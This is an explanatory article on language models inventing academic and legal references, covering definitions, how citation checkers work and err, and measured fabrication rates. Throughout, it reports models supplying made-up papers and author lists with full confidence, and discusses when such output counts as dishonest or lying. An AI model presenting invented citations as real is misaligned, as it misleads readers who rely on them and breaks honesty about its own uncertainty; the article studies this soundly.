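# Invented References as a Measure of Honesty in Language Models

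## What is a fabricated reference, and why might it reveal honesty?

A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist, as far as a search of the relevant indexes can show. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce these references often enough that some have appeared in scientific papers, government reports and court filings. Most other things that models make up are hard to check in bulk, but a computer can search a database for a paper's title in seconds. Researchers have used such checks to study how models make things up, and the share of invented references in a model's answers might also serve as a test of its honesty.

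A paper on measuring uncertainty in language models, presented at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences, cited a 2021 preprint called "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL: A single transformer for all tasks". The reference listed Alex Wang, Rishi Bommasani, Dan Hendrycks, Daniel Song and Zhilin Zhang as authors and gave a number on arXiv, the server where most machine learning papers first appear, but no such paper exists. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, included it among a hundred suspect references (GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text).

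Nearly every part of the reference is real, though. Bommasani and Hendrycks are well-known AI researchers. EFL is a real method, and *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2021) introduced it a few months before the supposed preprint, although that Wang is Sinong Wang, not Alex. The arXiv number is also real, but it belongs to *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of ways to prompt language models. A reader who clicked the link would find a real paper on a related subject and might well check no further.

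This reference is fabricated because the paper does not exist; a number that leads to a different paper would not be enough. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, report that a model gave the exact title of a published study of cardiovascular fat tissue with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. That is a metadata error, meaning that the work exists but the reference gets its author, year, venue or identifier wrong. The GPTZero list also contains metadata errors. One entry cites MuSR, a real test of reasoning in language models, but leaves out two of its authors, adds someone who was not an author, and gives the wrong conference and year. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the same hundred references and put 27, including MuSR, in a category for blends of real and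 invented details. So not all of the hundred "hallucinations" are fabricated references in the strict sense.

The two can be hard to tell apart, since enough wrong details will make a real paper unfindable. In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) suggests counting a reference as hallucinated if the average reader cannot work out, in a reasonable time, which paper the authors had in mind. The MuSR reference is not hallucinated by this test, because a reader can easily identify the paper.

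An unsupported citation refers to a real work that does not support the claim it is cited for. Emsley (2023), in the editorial *ChatGPT*, describes asking the chatbot for literature on antipsychotic treatment and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. ChatGPT supplied five references. One was a real, well-known study of brain changes over time, but it did not focus on the thalamus. Emsley could not trace three of the others. A database search would have caught those three but not the real study. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) gives unsupported citations their own level on a severity scale, for references whose details are all correct but whose content does not back the claim. Detecting them requires a person or a system to read the cited paper. Topaz and colleagues did not attempt this because, they reasoned, several papers may support the same passage and only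 experts can judge how well.

### How a model writes a reference from memory

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Later training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

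Suppose a user asks an assistant for a paper on few-shot learning and gives it no web search or other lookup tool, so that it answers from memory. The model writes the reference one token at a time, and the probability of the whole string is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

No term in that product represents whether the paper exists. This hardly matters for a famous paper, because the training text repeats its authors and title so often that one continuation dominates at every step and the model produces a correct reference. When the paper is obscure, or no paper fits the request, several continuations may be about equally likely at each step, and the model still produces one of them. A plausible first author makes certain coauthors likely, and the authors make certain title words likely. Each part of the finished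 reference can therefore be plausible given the parts before it, even if no such paper exists.

Fabricated references look as we would expect from this account. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes surnames from the right field recombined into author lists that match no paper, respectable venues paired with titles they never published, and titles that nearly paraphrase real ones. Wrong identifiers can also follow a pattern. Alkaissi and McFarlane (2023), in *Artificial Hallucinations in ChatGPT*, asked the chatbot for references on bone loss and homocysteine, an amino acid. It gave five, but none of the titles existed, and every PubMed number belonged to an unrelated paper. One reference, "Homocysteine and bone metabolism", was dated October 2002, and its number belonged to a urology paper on titanium staples published that same month. PubMed numbers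 rise over time, so the number roughly fit the reference's date.

One advantage of the homocysteine reference over the EFL one is that nobody doubts what wrote it. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, warn that an invented reference in a published paper does not prove that the authors used AI to write it, because authors also copy entries from Google Scholar and reference managers that may already be wrong. Anyone who wants to measure a model therefore has to question it directly.

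A model might likewise repeat an invented reference from its training text. Ansari suggests that this happened with one of the NeurIPS references, having found the same entry in an earlier preprint, but the preprint looks like a draft of the NeurIPS paper itself, so this is weak evidence. Topaz and colleagues have better evidence. They took 50 passages from published papers that cited an invented reference, removed the reference and asked 26 models to supply it. The models' titles bore little resemblance to the published inventions (0.34 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical) and the identifiers almost never matched, so models mostly seem to make up new references rather than repeat existing inventions.

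Researchers check whether a cited paper exists by searching a bibliographic index, which is a database of publications. Naser (2026) used three in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*. Crossref holds the identifiers and details that publishers register, OpenAlex has broader coverage of preprints and open-access work, and Semantic Scholar fills gaps in computer science and biomedicine. PubMed, the index used for the numbers above, covers biomedicine. A model answering from memory can't search any of these indexes.

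### Accuracy, honesty and lies

A model is accurate when what it believes or says is true, and honest when what it says matches what it believes, including how sure it is. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) draws much the same distinction between a "truthful" system, which says only what is true, and an honest one, which says only what it believes. Checking accuracy means comparing a statement with the world, while checking honesty means comparing it with the system's beliefs, which are much harder to determine.

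In *The MASK Benchmark*, a test that puts models under pressure to lie, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) distinguish inaccuracy from lying. A model is inaccurate when what it believes differs from the truth. It lies when it states something other than what it believes in order to make somebody accept the statement. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood, so they can measure lying without settling whether a program can believe anything in the human sense.

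A false statement is not necessarily a lie. Someone who believes the myth that humans use 10% of their brains, and repeats it, is wrong but honest. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, point out that a true statement can also be dishonest. In an example they borrow, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him last night. A reference can mislead in the same way if a writer knowingly cites a real paper that does not support the claim and expects the reader not to open it.

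Suppose an assistant wrote the EFL reference. If the model is asked neutrally and repeatedly whether the paper exists and consistently answers that it does, the model is inaccurate but honest, whereas if it consistently answers that the paper doesn't exist, supplying the reference was dishonest. More likely, the model probably has no settled answer and gives a different set of authors each time. Ren and colleagues treat cases without a consistent belief separately and do not count them as lies, which seems right. But five named authors, a title and a working identifier convey a good deal of certainty. If honesty includes conveying how sure one is, a guess in that form falls short of it, whether or not it counts as a lie.

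Nejati-Mehr and colleagues offer one explanation. They argue that an act is honest to the extent that it gives the other person good reason for trust, and that a speaker has to consider whether the listener, given what is at stake, will rely on the claim. People who ask for a reference usually intend to rely on it. But they restrict honesty to systems that it makes sense to treat as persons, and a reader may doubt that a chatbot qualifies.

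Others would rather judge models without reference to what they believe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that honesty has no working definition where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true. Evans and colleagues had already proposed a standard that avoids this problem by forbidding "negligent falsehoods", statements that a present-day system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Many invented references would break that rule, and people could enforce it without looking inside the model. However, the rule cannot distinguish a model that misleads from one that merely falls below the standard of its time, which is most of what people want a measure of honesty to do.

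### The fruit fly argument

*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) made the original case for studying invented references, proposing them as a "model organism" for hallucination research. Biologists study the fruit fly because it is cheap and convenient, and because much of what they learn from it holds for other animals. Invented references were meant to play the same role in the study of what models make up.

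Agrawal and colleagues define hallucination as fabricated text with little or no grounding in the training data. (Emsley dislikes the word, since a hallucination is a false perception, and prefers "fabrication", or "confabulation" if one assumes no malice.) Under this definition, a model that repeats the 10% myth from its training data is not hallucinating, even though the myth is false. A strict check would therefore require the training data, which outside researchers usually cannot see. For references, they can use a web search instead. A title has fixed wording and publishers want people to find it, so almost any title in the training data will also turn up in a search, and most titles are too specific to occur by accident. Agrawal and colleagues searched Bing for each generated title in quotation marks and labelled it hallucinated if nothing came back. Four computer scientists checked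 a hundred of these labels by hand, and each agreed with at least 99. Ordinary factual claims are much harder to check, because a writer can phrase them in countless ways and outsiders have no good way to tell whether the training data contained them.

Some references are hard to classify as fabricated or real. Many of the invented titles combined existing ones, and Agrawal and colleagues concede that a yes-or-no label doesn't fit well when a title merely shortens or extends a real one.

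They proposed a way to study hallucination and tested whether a model's own answers about a reference reveal that it is invented. They did not offer the fabrication rate (fabricated references as a share of a stated total, such as all responses) as a measure of honesty. They come closest in an aside, where they note that people sometimes describe the difference between grounded and correct text as one between honesty and truthfulness. These distinctions don't quite match, because grounding depends on how a text relates to the training data, while honesty depends on how a statement relates to what the model holds to be true. For example, an assistant that gives a half-remembered title and says the paper may not exist has produced ungrounded text but has been honest about it.

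Treating the rate as a measure of honesty is thus a further inference. It is tempting because whenever a model invents a reference, it could instead have honestly declined by saying that it had no reliable reference to give. In the study by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined in about half of its responses, while most of the 26 models never did.

Judging a model's honesty by its fabricated references would require, among other things, that checking whether a reference exists be easy and almost always accurate. If the index used for checking lacks a real paper, a correct reference to that paper will look fabricated.

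The fabrication rate would also have to depend on what the model holds to be true, not just on how much it remembers. Suppose models A and B each receive a hundred requests. Model A recalls 90 real papers and invents 10. Model B recalls 40, declines 50 times and invents 10. Both fabricate in 10% of their responses, but model A invents a paper every time it can't recall one, while model B declines in 50 of 60 such cases.

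Finally, a model's behavior with references would have to correlate with its behavior elsewhere, especially where nobody can look up the answer. Fruit flies are useful to biologists because they share many biological mechanisms with other animals, but a similar link between references and a model's other behavior has yet to be shown. Agrawal and colleagues hoped that their methods would carry over to other kinds of hallucination, and left the question to future work.

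## How is a reference checked by machine, and how often is the check wrong?

To measure a model's fabrication rate, a program asks the model for references, extracts them from the answer, searches several indexes for each one, compares titles, follows any identifier and assigns a label. Each step can introduce mistakes, and the label depends on a cut-off the researchers choose. In one large study, a lower cut-off would have reduced the share of references counted as invented from 42% to 17%.

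### From prompt to search

Researchers word the prompt so that a program can parse the answer. Naser asked ten models for at least eight papers on a topic, each with its full title, authors, venue and year, and told them to cite only papers they were confident existed. Topaz and colleagues also asked for a PubMed number or a DOI, the permanent code that publishers register for an article.

The program then splits each reference into its parts. This is fairly easy when the model follows a set format, and harder when the references are in the PDF of a published paper. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) reports that a parser with fixed rules extracted authors from PDFs with 85.6% accuracy. Having a language model reread the text raised this to 98.2%.

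A garbled title can make a real paper look invented. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for 111 million references taken from papers and preprints, and found no match for 4.9%. The share fell to 2.33% once they set aside websites and other non-academic sources, and to 1.54% after they extracted the titles again. About two thirds of the original failures therefore came from non-academic sources or badly extracted titles rather than invented papers.

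Since no index is complete, most studies use several. Naser queried Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar in turn. Topaz and colleagues used PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, while Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, used Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. A paper that appears only on Google Scholar could pass Topaz and colleagues' check and fail the other two.

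### Two matching rules

A search usually returns something, so the program has to decide whether the paper it found is the one the model cited. Naser gave each candidate a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement)

Title similarity here is the number of distinct words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. A reference that scores 80 or more on at least one index is a "confirmed" match, and one that scores 65 to 79 is "probable". Naser's headline rates count only confirmed matches as real and everything else as hallucinated. A perfect title match and the right year are enough to score 80, so such a reference counts as real even if its entire author list is invented.

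Topaz and colleagues compared titles character by character. They divided twice the number of matching characters by the combined length of the two titles, and a result of 0.90 or more made the paper a candidate. A person then checked every candidate to exclude different papers with nearly the same title. The researchers classified a reference as "verifiable" if its title matched and a PubMed number or DOI led to the same paper, as a "partial match" if the title matched but no identifier led to the paper, and as fabricated if the title matched nothing.

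Suppose a model cites the EFL paper, *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner*, as "Entailment as a Few-Shot Learner". It names the right authors but gives the year as 2022 instead of 2021. Counting "few-shot" as one word, the titles share four of five distinct words, so their similarity is 0.8. If a wrong year earns nothing, Naser's score is 100 × (0.48 + 0.2 + 0) = 68. The reference therefore counts as hallucinated if the cut-off is 80, but as real if it is 65.

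Under the other rule, the two titles have 29 and 31 characters without the hyphen, and 29 of them match, which gives 58/60, or 0.97. A reviewer would presumably accept the match, so the reference would count as verifiable if its DOI worked and as a partial match if it didn't, but not as fabricated. That seems the better result, because any reader could find the paper. The wrong year may not have come from the model. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, notes that small errors like this usually come from faulty source records, for example when Google Scholar merges several versions of a work.

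Both rules can also fail on a more ordinary mistake, such as leaving out a subtitle. The survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* has a ten-word subtitle. If a model omits it but gives the main title, authors and year correctly, the reference scores 57 under Naser's rule and 0.43 under that of Topaz and colleagues. Both rules would label the reference as invented unless an index also lists the paper under its short title. Manual review would not correct this, because the reviewers saw only titles that had already reached 0.90. Topaz and colleagues acknowledge that their method could misclassify a heavily reworded title.

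Identifiers are better at confirming that a paper exists than at showing that it doesn't. *MuninAI* (2026) cites work by Rao and Callison-Burch, who checked references field by field across 931 papers and found that the DOI was the field most often wrong. Topaz and colleagues found that 12% of responses named a real paper without a working identifier. When they accepted only PubMed numbers as identifiers, the verifiable share fell from 30.9% to 18.0%, but the fabricated share stayed at 55.4% of all responses because it depends only on the title search.

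### Moving the cut-off

Naser recalculated every rate with the lower cut-off of 65. The table gives the share of all references counted as hallucinated, for five of the ten models and for all ten together.

| Model | Cut-off of 80 | Cut-off of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
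| All ten models | 41.7% | 17.4% |

The change hardly affects GPT-5-mini, but it removes more than half of Claude Haiku 4.5's apparent inventions and nearly two thirds of Llama 4 Maverick's. It also changes the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.758 between the two lists, where 1 would mean the same order. By the paper's own figures, GPT-5-nano drops from second to fifth, Llama 4 Scout rises from ninth to sixth, and Kimi K2.5 becomes the worst of the ten. This contradicts Naser's statement that the top three and bottom two models keep their places.

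The looser cut-off appears to be closer to the truth. Of the references that the strict rule counts as hallucinated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. Naser drew 75 references from this band and had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for each one. It classified 71 of them as real, compared with 8 of 75 references from the lowest group and all 75 confirmed matches.

These samples allow a rough correction. Of the 69,557 references, about 16,900 fall in the middle band and 12,100 below it. If 4 in 75 of the first group and 67 in 75 of the second are invented, then about 11,700 references are invented, or 17% of the total. By this estimate, about 60% of the references that Naser counted as hallucinated in the headline rates refer to real papers. Most of them contain metadata errors or trivial differences in wording.

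The strict rates count some real papers as inventions, so they overstate how often models invent references. Naser calls them "conservative estimates of true hallucination", citing the 8 real papers in the lowest group, but a conservative estimate would err on the low side. Naser also calls them "conservative upper bounds". They are upper bounds, but the samples suggest that they are more than double the true rates.

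The judge was itself a language model, and its verdicts could change as search results do. It might also have accepted a garbled reference after finding the real paper behind it, though that would be the right verdict if the only question is whether the cited work exists.

### References that the program cannot settle

A check can also miss inventions. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* used a similar score from 0 to 1, weighting the title at 0.60, the authors at 0.20, the year at 0.15 and the venue at 0.05. It counted references that scored at least 0.85 as existing, those below 0.60 as fabricated, and the rest as "unresolved". The study tested four models with five kinds of prompt, and in every combination between 36% and 61% of the references were unresolved.

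The researchers then looked up 100 references by hand in Google Scholar and DBLP, an index of computer science. The program was usually right when it reached a verdict. Of the 32 references it labelled as existing, 31 were real, and of the 33 it labelled as fabricated, 29 were fabricated. It had left the other 35 unresolved. The researchers found that 16 of these were fabricated and 4 were real, but could not settle the remaining 15.

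With the plainest prompt, the program labelled 15.7% of Claude Sonnet's references as fabricated and 46.2% as unresolved. If 16 in 35 of the unresolved references are invented, the fabrication rate rises to about 37%. Across all twenty combinations, the same correction raises the range from 16–55% to 33–75%. Counting only the references labelled "fabricated" would therefore considerably understate every model's fabrication rate.

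In Naser's sample 95% of the near-matches were real, but here only 11% clearly were. Part of the difference probably comes from how each study compares titles. Naser's measure penalises every extra or missing word, while the other study's looser measure gives a perfect title score whenever all the words of one title appear in the other. The survey without its subtitle would easily pass the looser measure. But an invented title that shares most of its words with a real one also scores high, so the reference can land in the middle band even if its authors are wrong. The two studies also tested different models, and one used people for its audit while the other used GPT-4.1-mini.

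A score of 0.70 therefore has no fixed meaning. Researchers need to check a sample of their own near-matches before deciding how to count them. A rate published without such a check could be off by a factor of two in either direction.

### Real works missing from the indexes, and invented works in them

These rules all treat a work as invented if the indexes don't contain it. This is reasonable for recent research in English, which is mostly what these studies asked about, but less so elsewhere. Many older books never received a DOI, and indexes such as Crossref and PubMed are not built to hold court decisions, so anyone checking a legal citation needs a source that covers case law. Naser warns that record-keeping also differs in the humanities, many social sciences and scholarship in other languages. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* notes that even in computer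 science, workshop papers and articles from regional venues may be missing from both indexes it used.

Adding a broad index helps find real works that narrower indexes miss. Topaz and colleagues asked only about biomedicine, but through OpenAlex they found 548 real works from outside the biomedical literature. Gaps in coverage can still distort comparisons between subjects. A model could recall books on German legal history as reliably as papers on machine learning and still appear to invent far more of the books if the indexes list fewer of them.

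Auditors of published papers can partly correct for database gaps by subtracting the share of references that had no match before chatbots became common, as Zhao and colleagues did. A test of a model has no such baseline, but researchers could run real references from the same field through the checker and count how many it rejects.

The indexes also contain entries for works that don't exist. Google Scholar creates an entry for a work even when its only evidence is a citation in another paper. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of references that have such an entry but match no real publication, with a steep rise since 2024. Their own check would pass an invented reference that enough authors had copied, because it accepts a title that several papers have cited even if nobody can find the work.

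This is probably still a minor problem for tests of models, because models mostly make up new references, which no index will contain yet. A checker can also require better evidence. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) instruct their program to reject a match if the only evidence for it is another paper's bibliography.

### How accurate are the checking tools?

CiteAudit is a checking tool and a set of 9,442 labelled references for testing such tools. The tool uses language models to extract a reference, search the web and then Google Scholar, and compare the details. Shi and colleagues report that it was 96.6% accurate on a test set whose fake references they made by altering real ones, and 94.9% accurate on references collected from actual manuscripts.

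On the second set, however, the tool flagged 593 references as fake and 149 of them were real. Its precision, the share of flagged references that are in fact fake, fell from 94.7% to 74.9%. This is mostly because fakes made up 41% of the first set and only 14% of the second. When fakes are rare, even a small error rate on real references produces many false alarms. If p is the true share of fakes, r the share of fakes that the tool catches and f the share of real references that it wrongly flags, then

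share flagged = r × p + f × (1 − p)

In the second set, r was 0.951 and f was 0.052. With those values, the measured rate would be 50% for a model that invents half of its references, 14% for one that invents 10%, and 6% for one that invents 1%. The check is therefore good enough to identify a bad model, but it would overstate how often a very good one invents references, and this problem will grow as models improve.

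CiteAudit's "fake" label also covers more than fabrication. Shi and colleagues count a reference as fake if any key detail is wrong, after allowing for variations such as abbreviated names. Of the 2,500 fakes in their first set, 1,500 have the correct title of a real paper but a false author list, venue, year or identifier. Flagging these metadata errors is useful, but a count that includes them is not a fabrication rate.

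Shi and colleagues argue that their altered references resemble natural errors, since GPTZero's checker caught 72% of the fakes in both sets. But both tools wrongly flagged real references far more often in the second set. GPTZero's rate rose from 17% in the first set to 47% in the second, and GPT-5.2, which flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the first, flagged 48% in the second. A tool's results on tidy references from databases seem to be a poor guide to its results on the untidy ones that people write.

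Li and colleagues built a rival tool, CiteTracer, which has a third label for cases that the evidence cannot settle, such as "Mike" for "Michael" in an author's name. It assigned the correct label and type of error to 97.1% of 2,450 test references. It wrongly flagged 3.3% of the real references when they came from clean bibliography files and 6.8% when it read them from PDFs. In the same test, GPTZero flagged 37% of the real references and missed about a third of the altered ones.

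CiteTracer also flagged 929 of 957 references that conference organisers had rejected as fabricated, and marked the other 28 as uncertain. The set contained no real references, so we can't tell from it how many false alarms the tool would raise at a conference. Both tools did best on tests that their own developers designed.

### What a check costs

Machine checking is fast. Checking a reference against Naser's three indexes took a median of 1.2 seconds, so checking all 69,557 one after another would take about a day. CiteAudit takes 11.2 seconds to check ten references. Its makers list a price of $0.50 per million tokens read and $3 per million written. If a check reads 5,000 tokens of search results and writes 200, the language model costs about a third of a cent per reference, not counting search fees.

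CiteTracer is slower, at about one reference every two seconds, even though fixed rules settle most cases without a language model. Li and colleagues warn that sending many searches at once can hit the indexes' usage limits, so the tool finds less evidence. Checking references too quickly may therefore cause more real papers to be labeled as invented.

People check references far more slowly than machines do. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic check on 2.2 million references in published papers. Sixteen people then took about a month to review the 2,530 it flagged, roughly 160 each, and confirmed only 739 as invalid. At that pace, one person would need more than 35 years to check all of Naser's references by hand, although flagged references are presumably harder to check than most.

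Xu and colleagues required a title similarity above 0.9, which allows a difference of one or two words in a long title. In their data, only 0.4% of references in real papers fell at or below this cut-off, compared with 50.3% of model-generated references. But 71% of the flags were false alarms, because invalid references are so rare in published papers. The same cut-off would produce a much smaller share of false alarms in a test of a model that invents a third of its references.

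To measure a rate, it is enough to check by hand a random sample of references from each of the program's labels and adjust the total accordingly, as with Naser's figures above. At the pace of Xu and colleagues, one person could check a few hundred references for each model in a month or two. Naser's samples of 75 references are large enough to correct the overall rate, but with ten models, each sample has only seven or eight references per model. That is too few to establish whether Claude Haiku 4.5 really invents more references than Kimi K2.5.

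## How often do models invent references when answering from memory?

When answering from memory, the models researchers have tested invent references in between a tenth and nearly all of their responses. The rate depends most on the model, but the topic and the prompt also make a large difference. For example, GPT-4o invented 6% of its references in literature reviews on depression and 29% in reviews on body dysmorphic disorder, which has a much smaller literature.

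### One missing reference, 26 models

Topaz and colleagues ran the broadest test of recent models. They took 69 passages from published papers in ten areas of biomedicine and replaced one reference in each with a placeholder. They then asked 26 models from eight developers, none with web search, to supply the missing reference in full. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, came out in March 2023 and the newest, Claude Opus 4.8, in May 2026. The researchers used two wordings of the prompt, repeated the runs, and varied the temperature (how much chance affects each choice of token) where the developer allowed it. This produced 24,518 usable responses.

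The models invented the reference in 55.4% of these responses, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.2% to 60.5%. Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral, did so in 98.4% of its responses. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.0%) and GPT-5.5 (14.5%) had slightly higher rates and answered nearly every time.

The five models released in 2026 invented a reference in 35.3% of their responses. That figure depends heavily on Mistral Small, which had a rate of 71.4% and produced about half of the group's inventions. The other four had a combined rate of about 24%, with individual rates ranging from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 40.2% for Grok 4.3.

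Even when a model named a real paper, it often invented some of the authors. Among references with a real title and a working identifier, 97.1% had the right journal and 95.8% the right year, but only 51.7% had the right authors. Typically the first author was correct and the model made up the rest. A likely reason is that other papers mention a work as "Smith et al." far more often than they list everyone who wrote it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers about equally often (77.6% and 76.6% of responses), but Opus got the authors right in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet in only 28.7%. Wrong authors on a real paper count as a metadata error, so they don't raise the fabrication rate. The models got every field right in 14.9% of all responses, and the best model did so in 54.6%.

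The choice of passages may have made the test unusually hard. In 50 of the 69 passages, the original reference was itself invented, so there may not always be a real paper that fits. A model could still avoid inventing a reference by naming any real paper on the subject, since the check doesn't cover whether the paper supports the passage. The other 19 passages had real references, and a separate rate for them could show how much this matters, but the paper doesn't give one.

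The number of responses per model also varied, from 382 to 1,378, and three models received only 48 to 53 of the passages. This matters less, since weighting every model equally changes the overall rate only to 54.7%.

### What the 41.7% in Naser's study includes

Naser tested ten mostly small or mid-sized models on 101 topics in four fields. Some prompts asked for the most influential papers on a topic, others for the most significant advances between 2020 and 2025. Under the strict cut-off, which counts many real papers as inventions, 55.0% of references counted as invented when the prompt asked for influential papers and 74.1% when it asked for recent advances. Both rates are well above the overall rate of 41.7%, so the overall rate can't be a simple pooling of the two.

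The likely explanation is another set of prompts, in which Naser gave the models a list of candidate papers and told them to choose five. The total of 69,557 references includes these choices, although choosing from a list requires no recall.

Naser does not report how many references came from the lists, but the design allows a rough estimate. The models gave 15,150 responses, of which 3,030 were controls without references and 6,060 tested memory (101 topics, two wordings, three repetitions and ten models). The other 6,060 were responses to the lists. At five papers each, they would contain 30,300 references, or 44% of the total, leaving about 39,300 from memory. After correction for near-matches, about 11,700 of all the references appear to be invented. If nearly all of these came from memory, the models invented about 30% of the references they recalled, compared with 17% of all references.

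That 30% is probably somewhat high. GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 have more unconfirmed references than this calculation allows, so either they chose fewer than five papers from some lists or the program failed to confirm some of their choices.

The lists also cast doubt on the ranking of the models. GPT-5-mini came first with a rate of 11.4%, but it gave only 3,555 references, about half as many as most of the others. If it usually chose five papers from a list, most of its references came from the lists, and its rate from memory could be much higher.

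It is also unclear how many references the rates for recent and seminal work are based on. If the two groups were equal in size, the chi-squared statistic of 917.6 and the gap of 19.1 points imply about 23,000 references, but the published effect size implies all 69,557. All ten models did worse when asked for recent work, so I would trust the direction of the difference more than its size.

### Recent work, fields and unfamiliar topics

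Recent papers are harder to recall because fewer other texts mention them, and the newest may postdate the training data. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* tested this more directly. Its four models wrote a paragraph with five references on each of 144 questions, first without restrictions and then with a strict range of publication years. Every range ended in 2025, and the median length was five years. With the date restriction, the share of references that the program could confirm fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. The share it labelled as fabricated rose from 15.7% to 34.7% for Claude Sonnet and from 28.1% to 45.1% for GPT-4o. Fewer than 3% of the references fell outside the required years, so the models evidently supplied a date in the range even when they could not recall a suitable paper.

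The field seems to matter too, but the evidence is less consistent. By Naser's strict count, the rate was 26.6% in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser attributes this order to the training data, since AI researchers post most of their papers freely online while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. However, these rates include the choices from lists, and a field with messier records would also do worse under a strict cut-off.

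The other study found no such advantage for computing. Across all its prompts, the program confirmed 13.2% of references in computer science and software engineering, compared with 12.0% overall. The social sciences did best, with 18.7%. With only 24 questions per field, neither result is strong evidence of which fields are hardest in general.

In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews on mental disorders, each with at least 20 references, and looked up all 176 references by hand. GPT-4o had invented 35 of them (19.9%). The rate was 6% for major depression (4 of 68), 28% for binge eating disorder (17 of 60) and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder (14 of 48).

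Narrowing the topic had a less consistent effect. For binge eating disorder, the rate rose from 17% in a general review to 46% in a review of digital treatments, but for body dysmorphic disorder it fell from 32% to 24%. Each figure comes from a single review, so another run could give different rates.

Naser cites an older study, from 2024, in which Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval found that more than 30% of GPT-3.5's references on economic topics did not exist, and that the model became less reliable as prompts became more specialised.

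Obscurity can't be the whole explanation, because the topics that produce the most invented references differ between models. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked three models for ten recent papers on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of brain injuries and disorders. They turned web search off, and two experts checked every reference without knowing which model had written it. DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. On treatment-resistant pressure inside the skull, GPT-5.3 invented seven of its ten references and Grok-4 none. On one type of bleeding around the brain, GPT-5.3 invented three and Grok-4 nine. But each model gave its ten references on a topic in a single answer, so they are not ten independent trials.

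### Why invented laws are rare

The rate depends heavily on the kind of thing a model cites, as legal references show. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 numbered citations to Colombian legal provisions by 15 models. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a provision that did not exist. A language model classified the citations, and its verdicts on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation matched those of a three-person legal team in 91% of cases.

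The models do not know Colombian law better than biomedicine, but their guesses lead to different errors in the two fields. The articles of a law have sequential numbers, so a guessed number will usually belong to a real article, and the error is an unsupported citation. In biomedicine the models produce fabricated references instead, because a guessed title will almost never belong to a real paper.

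Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, found a similar pattern when asking three models which article of a data protection law covers a given matter. The models gave a wrong article in 0% to 6% of responses about the European Union's GDPR, which people often discuss online, and in 60% to 77% of responses about the Saudi equivalent. Asking in Arabic instead of English made little difference, so the errors depended on how well the models knew the law. Alrajeh calls all these errors fabrications, but for the Saudi law the models mostly chose the wrong one of its 43 articles rather than citing an article that doesn't exist. Usage limits ended the study after 372 of the 720 planned responses.

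Court decisions are harder to guess than articles of a law, because the name of the case has to match its volume and page number. Recent studies don't give a clear rate for invented cases. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) described legal disputes from 1,000 real US court opinions to 21 models and asked which cases the court had cited. No model scored above 7 out of 100. For 20 of the 21, more than 94% of the low-scoring answers named a specific case or citation. Some of those cases may be real and even relevant, since the score only rewards cases that the court cited.

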